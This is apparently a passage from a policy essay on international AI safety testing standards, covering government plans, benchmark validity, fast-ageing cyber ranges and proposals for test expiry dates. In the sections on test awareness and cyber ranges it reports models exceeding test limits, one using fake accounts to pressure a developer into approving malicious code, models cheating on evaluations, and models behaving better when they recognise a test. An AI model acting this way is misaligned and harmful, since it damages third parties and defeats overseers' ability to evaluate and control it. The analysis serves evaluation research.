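The change takes a year, so if the replacement becomes outdated as quickly as AISI's own ranges, it could be out of date on its first day. WTO rules allow a government to skip the comment period and the waiting time when it faces an urgent safety or national security problem, which would cut the total to about four months. Waiting for ISO and IEC to revise their standard first would add at least 18 months.

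No foreign government can veto the new rule. The two partners have the most influence, because if they refuse to recognise the harder range, developers will have to run both ranges to sell in all three countries, and will surely complain to the government that made the rule. An EU member state would be in a weaker position, since it couldn't replace a harmonised standard alone. It would have to persuade the Commission to withdraw the listing, then wait for a replacement from JTC 21 or for common specifications.

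The government could have avoided most of this trouble when it wrote the rule. If the regulation had required "a cyber range that the national institute currently lists", the institute could have changed the range with one decision. The agreements with the partners could also have covered any range on each institute's list. This approach gives a few officials considerable power, so the law should require them to publish their reasons and should let developers appeal.

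### What governments and OpenAI want

By late 2026, governments and companies had proposed several plans for common AI standards. The plans differ most in where the standards would come from and whether anyone would have to follow them.

| Plan | Source of the standards | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US framework | CAISI and classified government tests | Voluntary on paper |
| China's system | TC260 at home; ISO, IEC and ITU abroad | Close to compulsory at home |
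| September call for control | Governments together, perhaps through a new institution | Mandatory testing before release |
| Paris Declaration | Existing frameworks, with help from the Network | Political promise |
| Manchester Compact | The G20 | Political promise, if members agree |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI and other national institutes | Each government decides |

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) finds that the framework works like one. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

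Marta Granados Hernández writes in an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the US government has had a classified benchmarking process since June, in addition to the tests that CAISI runs. A secret test can't become an international standard, but it can still influence how developers work, because every developer that wants a smooth release will prepare for it.

China has gone furthest in writing test numbers into its rules. Its committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, providers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 to the model and get acceptable answers to 90%. The model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless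 ones. The document is formally voluntary, but providers need official approval to offer such services to the public, and meeting its requirements is the obvious way to get that approval.

China has fixed the pass marks for these tests but requires providers to keep updating the questions. Much of the content is political, which would make the tests a poor basis for an international standard. Other Chinese documents are closer to Western practice. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance supports standards work through ITU, ISO and IEC, and China has proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation based in Shanghai. In its own AI plan, published the same month as China's action plan, the United States promised to counter Chinese influence in international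 bodies.

A group of middle-sized powers wants binding rules. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and coordinated common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. By 22 September, leaders or ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, but none from the US, China, the UK, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three days later, the number of countries had reached 26, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026).

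That week António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the UN General Assembly that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global AI standards (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026). The EU has more to gain from global standards than most, because a standard close to JTC 21's would spare European companies a second set of tests.

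In November, Britain, France, Japan, six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a softer text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised common technical standards and tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test protocols and benchmarks. Developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The repository is the most promising part because it would make methods easier to compare without obliging anyone to use a particular one.

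Britain wants a wider agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed Manchester Compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026). The G20 includes the US, China and India, which all stayed out of the September call.

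Shortly before the announcement, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That is a good reason to put duties in the compact and leave test methods out, which seems to be the plan.

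OpenAI proposed in September that the US lead work on global AI standards, with CAISI working alongside institutes in ten other countries. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards would cover how much AI research a company has automated, which automated processes need immediate human review, and how to classify incidents. They "would not be licenses", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. Less than two weeks earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had said that OpenAI wanted mandatory safety requirements in the US. The two positions are compatible if Congress makes the standards binding in the US.

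OpenAI compares its plan to aviation, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Formally, a country that can't meet an aviation standard may notify the UN's aviation agency of the difference and carry on. But the US also rates other countries' aviation regulators, and airlines from a country with a failing grade can't start new services to the US, which leaves small countries with less authority in practice. The duty to notify differences would still be worth copying for AI, since the notices would show standards writers which tests governments had stopped trusting.

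### One standard, several blocs or continued flux

None of these plans specifies a test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* found in 2025 that many such initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and the statements of late 2026 mostly do the same. The most likely result over the next few years is probably that laws settle into separate American, European and Chinese patterns while the tests for dangerous abilities keep changing.

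A single global standard would save developers money and stop them from seeking an easier test elsewhere. It could only come through a body that includes both the US and China, such as SC 42, where a quarter of the votes can block a revision. It would also give every country the same blind spots. Suppose any one test has a 20% chance of missing a certain danger. If every country uses that test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss it. If three blocs test the same model in different ways, and their tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

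Real tests borrow from one another, so the actual benefit of using different tests would be smaller. It would vanish if the bloc that found a danger didn't warn the others. Rivals have reasons to stay quiet, particularly when the danger is a hacking ability that their own intelligence services might want. A channel for warnings could therefore matter more than a shared test. The US and China were discussing a possible AI hotline in September, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine Britain sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

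A bloc could replace its test faster than the whole world could replace a shared one, because fewer governments would have to agree. But each bloc might defend its test as a matter of national prestige, as China did with WAPI. In the worst case, there would be three outdated tests, each with its own auditors and its own companies that had learned to pass it, and a developer could hold three certificates that provided little information about its current model.

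The tests themselves work best if they can keep changing, because institutes can then drop a test range as soon as models beat it, but constant change causes confusion. Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow at CEPA, fears a patchwork of overlapping evaluations, which companies have to pay for. This complaint is less persuasive for tests of dangerous abilities than for routine ones, because only a few developers build models strong enough to need them, and those developers can afford several. A common format for reporting results would remove much of the confusion without locking in the tests.

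Fort considered three groups in which national institutes could work on standards: the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, the US and China with some of those countries, or all countries. The smaller groups could act sooner, but they would leave most countries with standards they had no part in writing.

A global standard would at least give those countries a vote, though many lack the experts to use it. If rival blocs form, they would probably end up with the test favoured by whoever sells them models and data centres, and a country that bought from both China and the US might have to accept two tests. If no standard prevails, a ministry without its own institute has no obvious test to require and may take a company's word that its model is safe.

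Under WTO law (Article 12.4), other members should not expect developing countries to use international standards, including test methods, that don't suit their needs. But the right to refuse a standard is little help to a government without an alternative, which is why the September call includes a request for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region.

The greatest danger for a country that copies another country's test is missing an update, since it may not hear for years that the developers have replaced the test. It could protect itself by accepting any test that at least two independent institutes currently use, and by letting its approval of a test lapse after a year unless someone renews it. A small ministry could apply both rules using published reports, without a laboratory.

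## How good today's AI safety tests are, and how fast they age

A ministry that copies a test or a committee that standardises one also adopts its flaws. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found many flaws in AI tests, though most of it covers ordinary benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous abilities.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences using keywords and a language model, then had 29 experts check and read the remaining papers.

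| What the articles did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53% |
| Reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38% |
| Compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the tests' definitions of what they measure covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Reusing existing material in a test causes a different problem. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on its questions may still fail with larger numbers.

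Only 8% of the articles were about alignment, and none appeared after 2024. Two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately. The review's findings apply more to the existing tests a committee might borrow than to a purpose-built range like Zero Energy.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable or barely separated the models. If two of the remaining benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in much the same order. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and many pairs showed little or no agreement. A developer free to choose its own benchmark for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, could therefore choose one on which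 its model ranks well.

In a statistical comparison of benchmark pairs, sharing a score format (such as multiple choice) had about twice as large an effect on agreement as testing the same concept. When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model did the grading, testing the same concept no longer made two benchmarks agree more.

Scores on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, can depend on how well a model reasons as well as how biased it is. A typical question tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report for a new model.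 If a standard named it, models could appear less biased every year simply because they were getting better at reasoning.

Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement doesn't prove the safety benchmarks are bad, because safety may have several parts that don't correlate. A model can refuse to help build a weapon and still insult people. This point is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but it also counts against a standard that reduces safety to one score. The study covered only tests with a single question and answer, so it can't show whether cyber ranges have the same problem.

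A model that recovers a password hash from a simulated network, or range, has surely done some hacking, so the main doubt is whether it could do the same on a real network. Earlier in 2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut can score high without the skill the test was meant to measure.

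### Models that recognise a test

Tests of how a model tends to behave have a further weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source AI agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform and taking precautions to hide the agent's location. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

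A more serious case became public in August. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

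Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The cause affects how to interpret a clean result. Suppose a new model would still misbehave as often as Mythos 5, about 21% of the time, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in about 2% of test runs, and a tester who repeated the 43 runs would have a 40% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

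Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes. A committee could hardly write a rule for deciding when this has happened while two expert teams interpret the same evidence differently. A fixed, published test scenario would probably make the problem worse, because descriptions of it would end up in training data.

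The Mythos 5 incident also shows the risk of standardising a test's environment too early. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did for cyber tests, but it has since stopped doing so. If an international standard had required internet access to make results comparable, AISI would have had to choose between complying with the standard and protecting the public. Within eight weeks of disclosing the incident, AISI had also published results from a new simulation of this kind of attack, which a list of required tests from the spring would not have included. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often in the simulation than earlier OpenAI models did.

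### Effort and reporting

Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out an ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that token budgets had large effects on ordinary benchmark results, and the effect on hacking tests can be even larger. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, using a median of 73 million tokens. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some of its trend estimates. That cap would have stopped at least half of the Zero Energy runs before they had used 4% of the tokens they needed, and could have reduced the score to nearly zero.

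AISI adds that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A regulator that tests under a low, fixed cap might therefore see less need to update the test.

Readers could allow for these differences if testers reported their settings, but most don't. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that:

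- 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum number of tokens.
- For 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 52% of cases.

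Among results that both a developer and an outsider reported, the developers filled in none of these settings and the outsiders filled in 17%. Some developers may have recorded their settings but not published them in a form the team could collect. The study also covers all kinds of benchmarks, most of which nobody would use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Still, a rule that testers must state their settings would take very little effort to follow, and the market has evidently not produced one by itself.

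### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers use test results as evidence in wider risk assessments, and a standard could lock in the methods for those assessments too. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's assessments several times in 2026, providing a rare outside view of how well one leading company's methods work.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers don't want) was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".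 They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR reached similar verdicts on the risk that AI could automate research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

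The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous depends on tests that the model fails. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, which means models now score too high for the results to reveal much. A standard that relied on this kind of argument would therefore lose its evidence just as models became more dangerous. The same post reports that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

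The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the November review, METR saw far more private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. These terms of access and publication determine how much an outside review is worth, and they don't go out of date when a new model appears, so they may be a better basis for an early standard than any particular test.

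### How far models advance while a committee works

METR also measures how quickly models advance, mainly by their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

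ISO projects take 18, 24 or 36 months. If the trend continues, horizons will double every 3.6 months during that time. The last column assumes 40-hour weeks.

| Length of project | Doublings | Growth | A 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 | 32-fold | 864 hours, or 5 months of work |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100-fold | About 16 months of work |
| 36 months | 10 | About 1,000-fold | About 13 years of work |

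The bottom row is not a forecast. The trend could slow down or speed up, and METR's own estimates have changed. When METR (2026) switched to a new version of its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Those rates would give 10-fold and 18-fold growth over 18 months instead of 32-fold.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a test that is just hard enough when a committee starts work will probably be far too easy by the time ISO publishes the standard, and the first scheduled review may be another three to five years away.

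The calculation doesn't show that models will become 32 times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may matter more or less than going from 16 hours to 32, although both are doublings.

METR's trend doesn't show that every test ages at this rate, because it comes mostly from tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, so for now people still have to write the replacement tests.

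A very hard test would last longer but take a lot of work to build. To stay useful for 18 months at the November rate, a set of software tasks would need to include some that take a person 864 hours. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks to time them would require 86,400 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Testers can skip timing people, as AISI can with a cyber range, but then they have to guess how long the test will last.

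### Cyber ranges from April to December 2026

Estimates for hacking have changed even faster than those for software. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. A committee planning an 18-month project would have expected roughly 5-fold growth over the project using the November estimate, but 14-fold using the February one.

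AISI's ranges show what this meant in practice:

| Range | Simulated target | First model to solve it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | A later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December 2026 | Every completed run |

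In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model. The second row comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the December results as a rapid advance since April. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at a median cost of $168.

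These results show that a test can go from useful to useless with almost no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a regulator looking at its results would have had no reason to order a replacement test. We can't calculate a doubling time from these results, because the three ranges differ in type as well as difficulty.

Tests with several difficulty levels give more warning. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on one of Irregular's suites rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The top level remained unsolved. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Unless that was chance, the levels people assign are a poor guide to how difficult challenges are for models, and a standard that set its pass mark by level could set it too high or too low.

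### The case for early standards

Supporters of early standards can accept this evidence and still want a standard soon. Even an imperfect test sets a minimum, which matters most for developers who would otherwise test very little. Common rules also make results comparable, which they aren't now.

Cihon argued in 2019 for agreeing on ground rules before rivalry between companies and countries became intense. Suppose two developers can each test thoroughly or cut corners. If both test thoroughly, each gets a benefit of 10. If both cut corners, accidents damage the whole industry and each gets 7. If only one cuts corners, it releases its model first and gets 12, while the other gets 5. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both do, and each gets 7. An enforced standard would make both test thoroughly, so each would get 10.

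This argument works only if the required test prevents accidents. If the test misses the danger, the developers stay at 7 and also pay for the test. The argument also depends on enforcement, so a voluntary standard would do less than its supporters hope. But it is a reason not to wait for better tests, because rivalry could erode today's voluntary testing in the meantime.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is a later, more cautious effort toward the same goal. It collects practices for making tests valid and repeatable, from design through documentation, partly for developers who must evaluate their models under the EU AI Act. It presents these practices as a contribution to a young science.

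### The case against

Opponents worry that a standard would lock in weak proxies for safety and give people false assurance. The record of emissions and security tests supports the worry about lock-in. Whether a standard would give false assurance depends on how people respond to a passing result.

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test never fails a safe one. When the test is new, it catches 8 of the dangerous models, so 2 of the 92 that pass are dangerous, or about 2%. Later it catches only 2, so 8 of the 98 that pass are dangerous, or about 8%. A buyer who still assumes the original 2% underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly four.

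The outdated test still keeps 2 dangerous models off the market, so it is better than no test if everyone stays as careful as before. But if a pass leads people to drop so many other precautions that each dangerous model causes over 25% more harm, the outdated test is worse than no test. When the test was new, the harm per model would have had to increase fivefold to cancel its benefit.

The case against early standards is strongest where passing a test replaces other precautions, for example by creating a legal presumption of conformity or ending a regulator's inquiries. It is much weaker where the result is one piece of evidence among several. METR, which agreed with Anthropic while doubting its methods, treated reassuring results with the right amount of suspicion.

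### Dividing the work between slow and fast bodies

Roberts and Ziosi propose a compromise in which formal bodies would set standards only on settled matters, and newer, faster partner organisations would write the detailed technical specifications under those standards. They expect this to divide the work more clearly and reduce forum shopping. They studied bias, so the proposal needs checking against tests of dangerous abilities.

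The table is an attempt to do that, using the evidence above.

| Part of a protocol | Relevant evidence | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of settings and uncertainty | Usually missing, though easy to provide | Formal body, now |
| Reviewers' access and right to publish | Varies between reviews, but doesn't age with the models | Formal body, soon |
| Scoring format and grader | Can affect rankings more than the subject does | Fast body, with checks by people |
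| Token budget | A cap that suits one generation can hide the next one's ability | Fast body |
| Tasks and ranges | Can go from never solved to always solved in one generation | Fast body |
| Internet access and containment | AISI had to change its practice after an incident | Fast body, with power to act at once |
| Checks for test awareness | Experts disagree about the same case | Nobody yet |

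The proposal works well for the first two rows and for tasks and budgets. Its problem is the rows that only look like settled procedure. The choice between multiple-choice questions and a language-model grader can change which models look safe, but a committee could easily treat it as a technical detail. Internet access also seemed an ordinary part of the set-up until Mythos 5 misused it. Under this division of labour, the formal body would have to leave out anything that could change a result, even if everyone currently does it the same way.

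A body that can change tests quickly needs supervision too. AISI's internet policy was its own mistake, which it corrected quickly, but a fast body controlled by companies could adopt an easier test just as quickly. The formal standard could require the fast body to publish every change with its reasons and show how the change affects the scores of models it has already tested.

### Versions and expiry dates

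METR's change of task set shows how such a rule can work. METR published the estimates from both versions side by side and put the data for both in a public repository. Anyone who had relied on the 165-day figure could see how the new tasks changed it. A regulator with a limit tied to the old figure would have found the change awkward, but could at least have adjusted the limit.

Statistical methods can help keep results comparable when a test changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that people can compare two models that never took the same test. Results from a model that took both the old test and the new one help to link the two. This should work best where tests measure much the same thing, as reasoning benchmarks seem to. Desai and colleagues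 found weak agreement among safety benchmarks, which suggests that a single scale for refusal or bias would hide real differences.

Users also need to know when a version is out of date. The format that Reuel and colleagues designed has a field for whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded, but filling it in is voluntary. A formal standard could require it with almost no extra work.

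An expiry date ends a test's official status unless someone acts. The committee can roughly choose the date from how quickly the length of tasks models can manage doubles. If the hardest tasks in a set are four times as long as current models can manage, models need two doublings, or about seven months, to reach them, so the test should expire after that time. The committee should also retire the test early if a leading model solves nearly all of it. Early retirement alone isn't enough, because models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it in every completed run between one generation and the next.

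An expiry date won't help if committees renew the test out of habit. A better rule would allow renewal only if the leading models still scored differently on the test and a recent check against other evidence, such as incidents or expert attacks, had found no serious gap.

The law also has to cover what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. If the duty to test lapses too, developers gain from every delay. If all releases stop, governments will be under pressure to extend the old test. A third option is to assume that any new model stronger than those already tested has the dangerous ability the test was meant to detect, and to require safeguards against it until a current test shows otherwise. This would sometimes burden harmless models, so it should apply only to the most capable ones. Their developers might otherwise prefer to keep an easy test, but this rule would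 give them a reason to help get a harder one ready on time.
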